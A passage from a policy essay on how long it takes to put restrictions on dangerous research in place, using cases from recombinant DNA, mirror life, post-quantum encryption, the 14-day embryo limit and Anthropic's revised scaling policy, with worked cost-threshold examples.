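|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | September 1973 | July 1974 | June 1976, for institutions with NIH funding | 2 years 9 months |
| US pathogen research | 2004 | January 2012 | March 2012, for federal funding agencies | about 8 years |
| Autonomous weapons | November 2012 | 2019 | none yet | more than 14 years so far |
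| Mirror life | December 2024 | February 2025 | July 2026, for US federal funding | 1 year 7 months |

The starting points are a matter of judgment. The last figure would be 34 years if it were counted from the 1992 letter to *Science* about mirror life. The table also leaves out every danger that people warned about but nobody restricted, so an average of the finished cases would be too optimistic.

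Much of the time in the last column went to persuading people that a rule was needed. Strictly defined, lead time starts only when someone with authority decides to act.

| Restriction | Decision | In force | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US funding suspension | May 2025 | June 2025 | about 6 weeks |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | February 1975 | June 1976 | 16 months |
| New US policy on high-risk research | May 2025 | January 2027, if institutions meet the deadline | 20 months |
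| Treaty on autonomous weapons | November 2026 | 2031, if ratified as fast as the laser ban | nearly 5 years |

In the recombinant DNA row, the decision is the Asilomar agreement, although the scientists there had no legal authority. The treaty row is correct only if the talks succeed on time, and there is little reason to expect that given the previous 13 years.

### What makes a lead time short or long?

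Voluntary limits come first because the people who announce them don't need anyone's permission. The flu researchers could stop work as soon as they agreed among themselves, but they started again, which they were just as free to do.

Funding conditions take longer but are backed by penalties. Laws that cover everyone take the longest and may never pass. The United States still has no federal law covering all recombinant DNA research, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders now has the same gap. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the executive branch has set up a workable system for federally funded science, but that only Congress can extend it to everyone else. An official who needs to restrict private companies should therefore not count on doing so in the 16 or 20 months that a funding rule takes.

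The number of countries matters most when all of them have to agree. Suppose each of the 128 members of the weapons convention were 99% likely to accept a text, and each decided independently. The chance that all would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Under majority voting, the same text would be almost certain to pass. Real countries don't decide independently, and the objections to rules on autonomous weapons come from a few powerful ones. But a consensus rule lets any one of them delay the rest. Løvold reports that Russia held up the November conference on its first day by blocking the agenda.

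A restriction is also easier to put in place quickly when few laboratories do the work. In 1974, the eleven people who signed Berg's letter included several leaders of the new field, and 39 flu researchers could speak for much of theirs in 2012. The scientists who once hoped to build mirror life were a similarly small group. By contrast, the 2026 policy applies to all of the thousands of institutions with federal life-science funding. Each must appoint a contact person, train its researchers every year and staff a review committee with people who have no conflicts of interest.

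AI could make a restriction take longer to put in place while leaving less time to do it. If cheap robotic laboratories and AI models let many more groups do a kind of research, a restriction will have to reach many more people, some of them outside universities. None of the cases here shows this happening yet, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that a future field will be as easy to halt as recombinant DNA research was in 1974.

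A restriction is also quicker to write when its subject is easy to define. Officials restricted mirror life with a six-word footnote, since an organism either is or isn't built from mirror molecules. "Gain of function" is much harder to define. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that the term, in its broad sense, covers any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and that such changes often happen naturally. Regulators have to separate the small dangerous part of this category from the large harmless part, and American officials have now tried five times, in 2012, 2014, 2017, 2024 and 2026.

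The U.S. Government describes its latest attempt as a "single, clear standard". In the Huxiu article, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said that in practice it could be either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research related to infectious disease.

Vague wording can make a rule quicker to announce. The delegates in Geneva ended five days of argument by choosing the word "elaborate", which let each side keep its own view of what it had agreed to. Such arguments resume when diplomats have to settle whether the text is binding, or when a committee has to decide whether a particular tuberculosis study counts as dangerous. For planning, the date that matters is when researchers know what the rule forbids, which can be many months after the announcement.

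### Could AI speed up rule-making as well?

If AI shortened lead times as much as it shortened research, the safety margin would shrink only in proportion to the time left. AI can write a draft rule in minutes, but drafting seems to take up little of the lead time. The new US policy is 12 pages long, so writing out the text can't have taken most of the 441 days. For DNA screening, the text of a law already exists, according to NTI, but Congress has yet to vote on it.

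Amdahl's law applies to rulemaking as it does to research. Suppose a rule takes 20 months, with four spent on analysis and writing and 16 on consultation, approval and giving institutions time to prepare. If AI does the analysis and writing ten times as fast, the rule still takes 16.4 months, a saving of 18%.

Committees that already use AI provide a little evidence. The preface and acknowledgments of the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) describe a study that began in late 2024 and took more than a year, even with AI tools helping to outline and draft the report. The committee changed its focus in early 2025, three members resigned that April, one co-chair replaced another in May, and eight outside experts reviewed the draft. AI may have saved weeks of writing, but nobody has published an estimate of how long the same study would have taken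 without it.

Some steps are slow on purpose. A language model could sort thousands of comments on NIH's draft biosafety policy overnight, but people would still need the two-month comment period to read the draft, talk to colleagues and object. A government could shorten this period without AI, but it would miss mistakes that outsiders would have caught.

Reviewing individual projects looks more promising. The new national review body aims to finish each review within 90 days, or 30 for urgent projects. Since urgent reviews can apparently be done in a third of the time, other projects probably spend some of their 90 days waiting. AI would reduce that wait only if it shortened the queue, perhaps by preparing summaries or picking out simple cases. It could also lengthen the queue if scientists use it to write more proposals.

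Monitoring might gain the most, because there is far more material to check than people can read. Under the 2026 policy, the review body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers declare that their work is not restricted. A program could do a first check of every statement. For biological data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose software that scores the risk of a piece of work before it runs and passes suspicious cases to a person, much as DNA companies already flag sensitive orders. They also suggest watching for unusual behaviour, such as a surge in downloads.

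These proposals come without measurements of how much time they would save. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that too many false alarms would block legitimate work, and that nobody yet has good records of normal use. One of their suggestions is to recognise users by how they type and move the cursor. This requires months of tracking for each person, so a government that wanted it working when a restriction began would have to start collecting the data months earlier.

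## When should a restriction be brought forward?

Cryptographers already have a rule for when to start a slow change to guard against a danger that doesn't exist yet. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. As far as anyone knows, no such machine exists, but replacing the encryption takes years, and spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they have the machine.

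Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that the switch would be "neither easy nor fast" and that anyone with long-lived secrets should make it even sooner than others. The rule now called Mosca's inequality puts this in numbers. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to change the systems, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old code. An organisation should worry if

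*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose an agency's records must stay secret for ten years, switching to new encryption takes five years, and a machine that can break the current encryption arrives in 12. If the agency starts now, it will finish switching seven years before the machine exists, but some records will still be exposed too early. A record sent in year 4 must stay secret until year 14, and anyone who copied it can read it in year 12. The same is true of any record sent between year 2 and year 5: it can be read before its ten years are up. To protect all its records, the agency should have started three years ago (10 + 5 − 12 = 3).

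### How the encryption deadlines moved

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing* (2022) set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order signed on 22 June 2026, brought that date forward for the government's most sensitive systems. It gives agencies until the end of 2030 to adopt new ways of agreeing on secret keys, and until the end of 2031 to adopt new digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

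The extra year for signatures fits Mosca's rule, because *x*, the time the protection must last, is often close to zero for them. Most forged signatures are useful only while people still trust the old method, whereas a spy can store an encrypted message for a decade and still benefit from reading it.

The order moves the deadline for switching to quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030 only for priority systems, though *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes 2030 as the deadline for completing the switch. The budget director's plan, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), still gives agencies until 2035 to finish the rest. Agencies will spend 2026 and 2027 mostly finding out where they use the old encryption, run pilots in 2027 and 2028, and do most of the priority work between 2028 and 2030. NIST, the US standards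 agency, had already spent ten years choosing the replacement methods.

The June order gives quantum computers as its reason and does not mention AI. On 30 November, Anthropic published AI-assisted research on the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. Otto reports that the company found no practical way to break them but became "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affect some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

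Britain's cybersecurity agency kept its timetable, but its technology chief said the deadlines "aren't optional" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), which had made the discoveries, went further, announcing on 5 December that they would finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027.

| Systems | Earlier target | Target in December 2026 |
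|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive US federal systems | 2035 | end of 2030, or 2031 for signatures |
| Other US federal systems | 2035 | 2035 |
| Highest-priority British systems | end of 2030 | end of 2030 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | several years away | first half of 2027 |

In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should switch quickly anyway. These positions are consistent, because if *x* + *y* was already close to *z*, even a small cut in *z* is a reason to hurry.

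Moving early also has drawbacks. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that the NSA's advice surprised him because the replacement methods are all relatively new. People have had less time to look for flaws in them. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in its standards. Vought also lets agencies combine an old and a new method, so that an attacker would have to break both, but calls this an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

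### From encryption to research

In research policy, the time left corresponds to the time until someone breaks the code, and the lead time corresponds to the time needed to change systems. With ten years left and a lead time of six, the safety margin is four years. If AI cuts the time left by 30%, to seven years, the margin shrinks by 75%, to one year.

In general, if the time left is *T* and the lead time is *L*, the margin shrinks by

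*T* / (*T* − *L*)

times the percentage cut in the time left. Here that is 10/4, or 2.5. The same news about AI therefore matters far more to people negotiating a treaty than to a funder who can act in weeks. The table applies a 30% cut to the same invented danger, using lead times close to those of past restrictions.

| Restriction | Lead time | Margin before | Margin after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
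| Suspension of funding | 6 weeks | 9.9 years | 6.9 years | 30% |
| New funding policy | 20 months | 8.3 years | 5.3 years | 36% |
| Treaty | 5 years | 5 years | 2 years | 60% |

Mosca's *x* has a counterpart in research, because a restriction can't withdraw what scientists have already published. Suppose most of the work that makes the danger possible will appear in the last three of the ten years. A government that wants to prevent this needs its rule in force by year 7, which cuts its margin from four years to one. But a rule that starts earlier also stops more of the useful work.

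The main difference from encryption is that a restriction on research can stop people from doing valuable work, while leaving anyone outside its reach free to continue. New encryption costs money, but it protects data from anyone who breaks the old code and lets people keep communicating. Officials can use the margin to find the latest safe starting date for a restriction, but they also need to know its downsides to judge whether it is worth having.

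### The price of waiting another year

Suppose a branch of chemistry makes useful coatings for ships and bridges, but might one day produce a coating that poisons rivers for decades. A restriction would cost $3 billion a year, because some useful coatings would be delayed or never developed. If it were in place when the poisonous coating arrived, it would prevent $100 billion of damage.

An official who puts off the decision for a year leaves one more year uncovered. The uncovered year is not the coming one but the one that begins when the restriction would otherwise have taken effect. Waiting is worthwhile only while

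cost of a year's restriction > chance that the result arrives in the uncovered year × loss the restriction would prevent.

Dividing $3 billion by $100 billion gives a threshold of 3%. If the chance of arrival in the uncovered year is lower than that, the official should wait.

Now suppose chemists put the chance of the danger arriving at 1% a year for the next ten years and 4% a year for the 20 years after that. That implies even odds of arrival by about year 24, so people would probably call the danger "about 25 years away". In each of the first ten years, a restriction would cost $3 billion and prevent an expected loss of only $1 billion. After that, it would prevent an expected loss of $4 billion a year, which is more than it costs. If the restriction takes six years to put in place, the process must start in year 4, about 20 years before the estimated arrival.

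If AI doubles the pace of the science, the initial low-risk period shrinks from ten years to five, and the yearly chance rises to about 2% during that period and about 8% after it. The restriction should then be in force by year 5. Because the process takes six years, it should have started a year ago.

| Pace of science | Restriction needed by | Start a six-year process | Start a 20-month process |
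|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | year 10 | in 4 years | in 8.3 years |
| 1.25 times | year 8 | in 2 years | in 6.3 years |
| 1.5 times | year 6.7 | in 8 months | in 5 years |
| Twice | year 5 | a year ago | in 3.3 years |

If research moves at double the pace, an official who starts today will still leave one dangerous year without a restriction. Going without it that year saves $3 billion but adds an expected loss of $8 billion, for a net cost of $5 billion. Being early costs less per year. If the pace never changes, a restriction that takes effect in year 6 runs for four years before it is worth having, at a net cost of $2 billion a year.

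Officials won't know in advance whether the pace will double. Suppose it will either double immediately or stay the same. The chance of arrival in the year after year 5 is then 8% if the pace doubles and 1% if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by probability, exceeds 3% once the probability of doubling is above about 29%. An official who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will double the pace should therefore start as early as one who is certain of it.

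Starting the process doesn't commit officials to finishing it on schedule. If the pace has not risen by year 4, they can postpone the date the restriction takes effect. The restriction costs $3 billion a year only while it is in force, and drafting it costs far less. But even preparation may discourage talented people from entering a field they expect the government to close.

AI also changes the cost of a restriction. If useful coatings also arrive twice as fast, each year of restriction may cost $6 billion, which raises the threshold to 6%. The restriction is still needed by year 5, because 8% is above 6%. In general, if AI speeds up the benefits and the danger equally, a restriction becomes worthwhile at the same stage of the work as before, but laboratories reach that stage sooner. The stage changes only if AI affects one more than the other, for instance by making poisoned rivers much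 cheaper to clean.

### When AI's speed hardly matters

When to bring a restriction forward depends heavily on how the yearly cost compares with the possible loss. These cases use the chemists' forecast and keep the yearly cost fixed.

| Research | Yearly cost of restriction | Loss prevented | Threshold | Start at today's pace | Start at double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little use, vast harm | $10 million | $1 trillion | 0.001% | now | now |
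| Useful, serious harm | $3 billion | $100 billion | 3% | in 4 years | a year ago |
| Very useful, same harm | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10% | never | never |

When the harm is vast and the benefit small, officials should impose the restriction now, whether or not AI speeds up research. Even a forecaster who thought AI useless in laboratories would put the yearly chance of almost any danger worth discussing above one in 100,000.

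Adamala and colleagues saw creating mirror organisms roughly this way. The benefit is small but not zero, since the National Academies' report on synthetic cells includes a mirror microorganism for storing carbon among its eight cases. But the US government didn't need to know whether such an organism was 10 or 30 years away before it refused to fund attempts to make one, so better evidence about AI would not have changed that decision.

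AI's acceleration of science affects when to impose a restriction mainly in fields where useful research leads towards a danger without aiming at it. Restricting such work gives up benefits every year, which is a good reason to wait, and how long to wait depends on the pace of the science. Officials who want to know how fast AI is changing biology should study these fields most closely.

The same arithmetic could justify banning almost anything if the imagined disaster is large enough. A loss of $1,000 trillion would justify a $3 billion restriction if the yearly chance were one in 300,000, and nobody can estimate chances that small. Officials should demand as much evidence for the size of the loss as for the benefits, and should ask how much of that loss a restriction would prevent. If the research is valuable and the disaster speculative, it usually makes more sense to pay for studies of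 the harm first.

### Medicines that come late

Mirror molecules are a good example of what a badly drawn restriction could block. The enzymes that break down normal DNA and RNA don't work on their mirror images, so a medicine made from mirror molecules can last longer in the body. Chan and colleagues add that such molecules provoke a weaker immune response and could be useful in diagnostic tests. Speakers at the National Academies' workshop on mirror biology discussed sensors, new materials, long-lasting data storage and treatments for addiction. Two of them, Philip Dawson and Romy Chakraborty, said that mirror molecules offer significant benefits and few risks.

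If a medicine would help 50,000 patients a year, a rule that delayed it by two years would deny it to 100,000 people. They would be hard to identify, and few would know the rule had affected them, so officials may well give them too little weight.

The best reply is to keep the restriction narrow, since a ban on mirror organisms alone would not harm these patients. At the workshop, James Wagstaff suggested that mapping how research could gradually become dangerous might help people find clear limits that protect useful work. For the same reason, Chan and colleagues want safeguards proportionate to what a technology can do.

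A narrow restriction leaves less time between the last permitted experiment and the danger. If AI shortens that time, some people will want to restrict earlier research that might lead to medicines. They would need further justification, because the case for banning mirror organisms would not be enough.

A government could instead pause a whole field, but an early pause delays less than it appears to. Suppose AI will quadruple the pace of a field five years from now, whether or not anyone works in it before then. A two-year pause now would postpone two years of work that laboratories could later do in six months. A medicine or a danger that is ten years away at today's pace would arrive only six months late, so the pause would do little harm to patients but also add very little safety.

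### Work that moves elsewhere

The recent discoveries in cryptography have revived the objection, which George Church and others raised about mirror life, that restricted research will move elsewhere. In a section heading of *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) calls it "unwise" to tell AI companies to stop cryptographic research and predicts that doing so won't work. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made the companies shut down such research and has proposed rules for future work. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an interest in continuing, point out that American laboratories are not the only ones.

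How much this matters depends on whose benefits a government counts. Suppose half the coatings research moves abroad, so that the restriction prevents only $50 billion of damage. If the government counts only what its own people lose, the restriction still costs $3 billion a year, and the threshold doubles to 6%. The chance never rises above 4% a year at today's pace, so the restriction is never worth having, but at double the pace it reaches 8% and the restriction becomes worthwhile.

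If the government counts benefits to everyone, the useful work that moved abroad isn't lost. The loss from the restriction then also falls by about half, and the threshold returns to 3%. Persuading other countries to join would make the restriction more effective, but the government would then have to allow for the lead time of a treaty.

Anthropic and OpenAI have a stronger argument for continuing the research. They write that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". The argument works in cryptography because defenders can replace the encryption. It also works for a disease if the research leads to a vaccine. It works much less well for a danger with no good defence. Adamala and colleagues, for example, doubted that anyone could protect the world's crops and wildlife from mirror bacteria. Before accepting the argument in biology, an official should ask what defenders would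 do with the extra time.

### Restrictions that outlive their reason

The US rules on recombinant DNA are still in force after 50 years, though in a looser form, and the projects that American agencies paused in 2025 are still waiting for a review. The people who run a restriction face more blame for a disaster after they lift it than for the medicines it delays.

Keeping an unnecessary restriction on coatings for 30 years would cost $90 billion, almost as much as the disaster. The usual remedy is an expiry date, after which officials must justify the rule again. The Asilomar statement on mirror life similarly names the evidence that would change the signatories' minds.

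Expiry dates create a smaller problem, because restoring a lapsed restriction takes time. If it would take six years, officials should let the restriction lapse only if they expect the chance of the capability arriving to average less than 3% a year over those six years, however low the chance is this year. They could restore the restriction sooner if they suspended it instead and kept the legal text and review staff in place.

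### Guessing the numbers

All these calculations rely on figures that nobody can measure well, but not all of the figures need to be accurate. In the coatings example, the yearly chance jumps from 1% to 4% in year 10, so any threshold between those two figures gives the same starting date. At today's pace, officials should therefore start the restriction on the same date for any damage estimate between $75 billion and $300 billion.

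The timing of the jump matters much more than the exact amount of damage. If the jump comes in year 7, the process must start in year 1, but if it comes in year 13, the process can wait until year 7. This range reflects only the 30% error that Mullins allowed, and most of the long-range forecasts he checked missed by more than that. An official with a limited research budget should therefore spend it on estimating the date rather than on refining the damage figure.

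Cutting the lead time by a year adds as much to the safety margin as an extra year of time left. The lead time is also easier to learn about, and a government has at least some control over it. Vought asks federal agencies for a similar kind of preparation in their computer systems, called cryptographic agility, which is the ability to swap one encryption method for another with little disruption. Agencies with this ability have less need to predict which method will fail, or when. A government could prepare in the same way to restrict research by agreeing on definitions, drafting the rule and training reviewers before it needs them.

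### Lighter steps before a ban

So far the choice has been between a full restriction and nothing, but governments have less burdensome options. They can have experts review projects early or attach conditions to funding. Suppose the figures for the coatings field look like this, with each step including the ones above it.

| Step | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Yearly chance that justifies adding it |
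|---|---|---|---|
| Early review | $0.1 billion | $20 billion | 0.5% |
| Funding conditions | $1 billion | $60 billion | 2.25% |
| Legal ban | $3 billion | $100 billion | 5% |

The last column compares what each step adds. The ban costs $2 billion a year more than the funding conditions and prevents $40 billion more damage, so it is worth adding only if the yearly chance exceeds 5%. The threshold is only 3% when the ban is compared with doing nothing. A ban is harder to justify when cheaper measures already prevent much of the damage.

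At today's pace, early review is worthwhile immediately, funding conditions become worthwhile in year 10, and the ban never becomes worthwhile. At double the pace, the chance reaches 8% in year 5, and all three are worthwhile from then on. AI can therefore make a lighter step inadequate when it would otherwise have been enough, just by speeding up the research.

These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because nobody can count the accidents a review prevented. Review may also prevent less than officials hope, because a committee can judge only the projects it sees and funding conditions don't cover private companies. If the danger is most likely to come from a company, the middle row of the table would look much worse.

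Early review also improves forecasts, an advantage the table leaves out, because each year reviewers learn which projects are under way and how fast they are moving. The National Academies' report on synthetic cells discusses oversight across technology readiness levels, a scale from basic research to finished products. Under such a system, most early work would need only a light check, and the rules would tighten as a technology matured.

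Officials who start with lighter steps may treat them as a reason to postpone work on the ban. At double the pace, they have more than three years before they need to start writing the funding conditions, which take 20 months. But the ban takes six years to bring into force, so they are already a year late in starting it. If they wait until year 5 to see whether the funding conditions are enough, the ban will not be in force until year 11. By then, there will be about a 45% chance that the poisonous coating has already arrived.

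## Can governments wait for warning signs?

Starting a restriction on a chosen date means trusting a forecast, and long-range forecasts of science are often wrong by many years. A government could instead name an event in advance, called a trigger, and restrict the research once it happens. For the coatings, the trigger might be the first report of a coating that still kills fish after a year in a laboratory tank.

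A trigger partly allows for AI without anyone having to predict how much it speeds up research, because laboratories that work twice as fast reach the trigger in half the time. Suppose the poisonous coating is 20 years' work away at today's pace, the trigger is 12 years' work away, and a restriction takes six years to put in place. Officials who rely on the 20-year estimate will start work on the restriction in year 14.

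| Pace of science | Poisonous coating arrives | Restriction in force, if started in year 14 | Restriction in force, if started at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | year 20 | year 20 | year 18 |
| 1.5 times | year 13.3 | year 20 | year 14 |
| Twice | year 10 | year 20 | year 12 |

At double the pace, the restriction based on a date is ten years late and the one based on a trigger is two years late. The trigger fails because the eight years' work that follow it now take only four. If *g* is the work that remains after the trigger, in years at today's pace, *s* is the speed-up and *L* is the lead time, the restriction is in time only if

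*g* / *s* ≥ *L*.

In this example, the trigger stops working once the pace rises by more than a third.

### What makes a good trigger?

Officials can respond to a warning sign only after they learn of it, which can take months even when the sign is a public AI model's test score. OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team of virologists by April 2025, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported this in July. Such delays add to the lead time, as do arguments about whether the trigger has been met.

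A trigger needs clear wording to avoid those arguments. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues) compares strong and weak limits on research. One weak limit, from a report on human gene editing, allowed editing only for "serious" diseases. Everyone agrees that sickle cell disease is serious, but people disagree about deafness, so researchers can move from one case to the next without clearly crossing the limit. A limit can also be weak because it is arbitrary. If a rule allowed experiments on animals up to some level of intelligence, it would be hard to justify stopping at one species instead of the next.

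Their example of a strong line separates changes to one patient's body from changes that the patient's children would inherit. Anyone can understand the difference, and Devaraj and colleagues write that the line has held for 50 years, although in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. One known violator in half a century is a success if each violation harms a few people, but it would be a failure if a single violation could start something that spreads by itself.

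*Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Tucholski, 2026) describes how triggers based on categories can fit new research badly. Synthetic cells range from mixtures of chemicals that cannot reproduce to objects with their own genomes, and rules written for named organisms or DNA sequences were not designed for them. Tucholski favours judging a system by its properties and intended use. That would catch more of the research that matters, but a property is usually harder to check than a name on a list, so there would be more disputes.

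A trigger can also be wrong. Suppose ten of 100 research fields are heading towards a danger, and a sign appears in nine of those ten and in 18 of the 90 harmless fields. Officials who restrict every field that shows the sign will impose 27 restrictions, two thirds of them unnecessary, and will still miss one danger. They might accept that error rate for a light measure such as early review, but not for a ban. A later sign would usually produce fewer false alarms but leave less time to act.

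### Would anyone see mirror life coming?

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (July 2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues at RAND argue that governments should not wait for a sign of mirror life. They reject two common approaches. One is to adapt the rules as evidence comes in, which they think gives little protection because "there are few reliable early warning signs". The other is to respond once the danger exists, but they argue that containment and defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. RAND's short summary adds that the knowledge needed to repeat the work could then spread quickly.

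They therefore want the United States to start working in parallel on measures with long lead times, such as legislation, treaties and international engagement. If a law takes three years and a treaty takes five, a government that starts both together needs five years, while one that starts the treaty only after passing the law needs eight.

Some experience supports the view that warning signs are easy to miss. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that its author missed the early warning signs of mirror life until others presented the evidence, despite working both at the laboratory bench and on biosafety, a rare combination. If people with that background miss the signs, it is only mildly reassuring that nobody has seen any. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that somebody is pursuing a dangerous result, and that they would notice half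 of such efforts. If they notice nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%.

Participants in the National Academies' 2025 workshop disagreed about whether useful warning signs exist. James Smith wanted clear technical milestones at which research would stop so that people had time to weigh the risks and benefits. Andrew Ellington suggested one milestone as a possible red line. Joel Schneider noted that significant hurdles might remain after that milestone, according to the National Academies. If so, stopping there would leave a wide margin of safety but might give up useful research for little reason. Douglas Cameron wanted more precise terms. Without them, any trigger would be easy to dispute.

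Romy Chakraborty, by contrast, thought that choosing measures to reduce the risk was "currently premature" and called for collective brainstorming and careful analysis first. This conflicts less with RAND's advice than it seems to, because diplomats could begin talks before anyone had settled on measures and agree on them during the talks. But negotiators who start without agreement on the danger may spend years arguing about whether they need a treaty at all.

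Devaraj and colleagues agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, but they call the 2024 warning incomplete because it did not specify which research leading up to that step should remain allowed. Readers might take it to permit everything short of creating the bacteria, or to forbid anything that could ever contribute. They propose several possible lines and suggest that scientists and the public reassess the risks and benefits as research approaches each one. This requires people to notice when research is approaching a line, and RAND doubts they reliably would.

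RAND's case also depends on how dangerous mirror life would be. Kalra and colleagues treat the possibility of unacceptable risk as reason enough to plan now. Someone who shares some workshop speakers' doubts about the danger can accept that there would be little warning and still want more evidence before supporting a treaty. Even doubters might accept the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) reason to act early, which is that mirror bacteria would, by most accounts, bring little benefit.

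Early action can also be risky. Kalra and colleagues warn that if the United States worked only with its allies, it might provoke the competition it wanted to avoid. They put China first among the countries to engage, and want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects someone else of doing so.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

A trigger commits people to act later, and it is easiest to agree on when nobody is close to reaching it. A well-known example is the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in laboratories. An American ethics board proposed it in 1979, and a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock did the same in 1984. The British Parliament made it law in 1990, and other countries adopted it too.

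The committee wanted a limit that was easy to check, such as a count of days. At around day 14, an embryo begins to form a head end and a tail end. After that it can no longer split into twins, so some people took this as the point when it becomes an individual. The limit also barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for much longer than a week.

This changed in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the 14-day limit. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growth beyond 14 days from its guidelines' list of forbidden work. It set no new limit, but called for public discussion in each country and said a specialised review could permit longer experiments where they were legal and had public support.

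Supporters of the change argued that the following two weeks are among the least understood in human development, and that studying them could help explain miscarriages and birth defects. In 1984 the benefit was hypothetical, but by 2021 scientists could do the experiments, which was a new reason to reconsider the limit. Critics replied that a limit people drop as soon as it starts to restrict them had never been a meaningful one, and that removing it without setting a new numerical limit would damage public trust.

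The record gives both sides some support. For more than 30 years, nobody was able to break the 14-day limit. When scientists first could, they obeyed it, although going further might have brought them fame. But the international guidelines then kept the limit for only five more years. The guidelines could not change British law, so scientists in Britain still had to stop at 14 days.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

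AI companies have also set triggers for themselves. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that linked levels of AI ability to safeguards. The company would pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company called this "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

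In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps two conditional ones. The company will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has a clear lead over competitors, or to match its competitors if all of them have strong safety measures. Many of its other former promises are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's main stated reason for the change is that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

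Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had expected AI to cross a single, recognisable "risk line", but there turned out to be a wide grey zone where the evidence was unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer show that one risk was low. More than nine months later, even after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky feared that if the company paused in this grey zone, people would think it was raising a false alarm.

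The trigger also put pressure on the people who had to judge whether it had been met. Declaring that a model had reached the next level could have forced Anthropic to stop, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models had not. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he would prefer staff to report on risk without worrying that bad news might force a halt. A university committee would face similar pressure if it had to decide whether a result from its own laboratory should halt a whole field.

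In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at the online forum LessWrong, critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. One reader recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and objected that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the commitment. Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how few specific examples people had given. Others pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stood to gain financially from avoiding a pause.

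Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

### Revision or failure?

The scientists stopped at 14 days and Anthropic changed its policy before it had to pause, so neither change was simply a broken rule. One way to judge a revision is by whether the people who made it had learned something they could not have known when they set the limit.

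By this test, the embryo guidelines do fairly well, although people in 1984 could have guessed that longer experiments would be useful if they ever became possible. Anthropic's reasons are mixed. The grey zone seems to have been a real discovery, but competition was already a known problem, because METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies had discussed what to do if careless companies rushed ahead. Anthropic's first policy could have made its promise depend on competitors, but Williams and Freund note that it included only a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". A later version broadened the exception in a footnote. Anthropic had therefore made its promise look firmer than it could be, given the known problem of competition.

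It also matters who can relax a limit. A scientific society relaxed the embryo guidelines and Anthropic's board approved the company's new policy, so in both cases people with an interest in continuing the work had a large say. British scientists, however, could not relax the 14-day law themselves. Governments that want a trigger to hold should write it into law, or at least have someone outside the field decide whether it has been met.

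On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Good judgment can therefore produce a pause without a fixed rule, but outsiders can't predict when it will or how long the pause will last.

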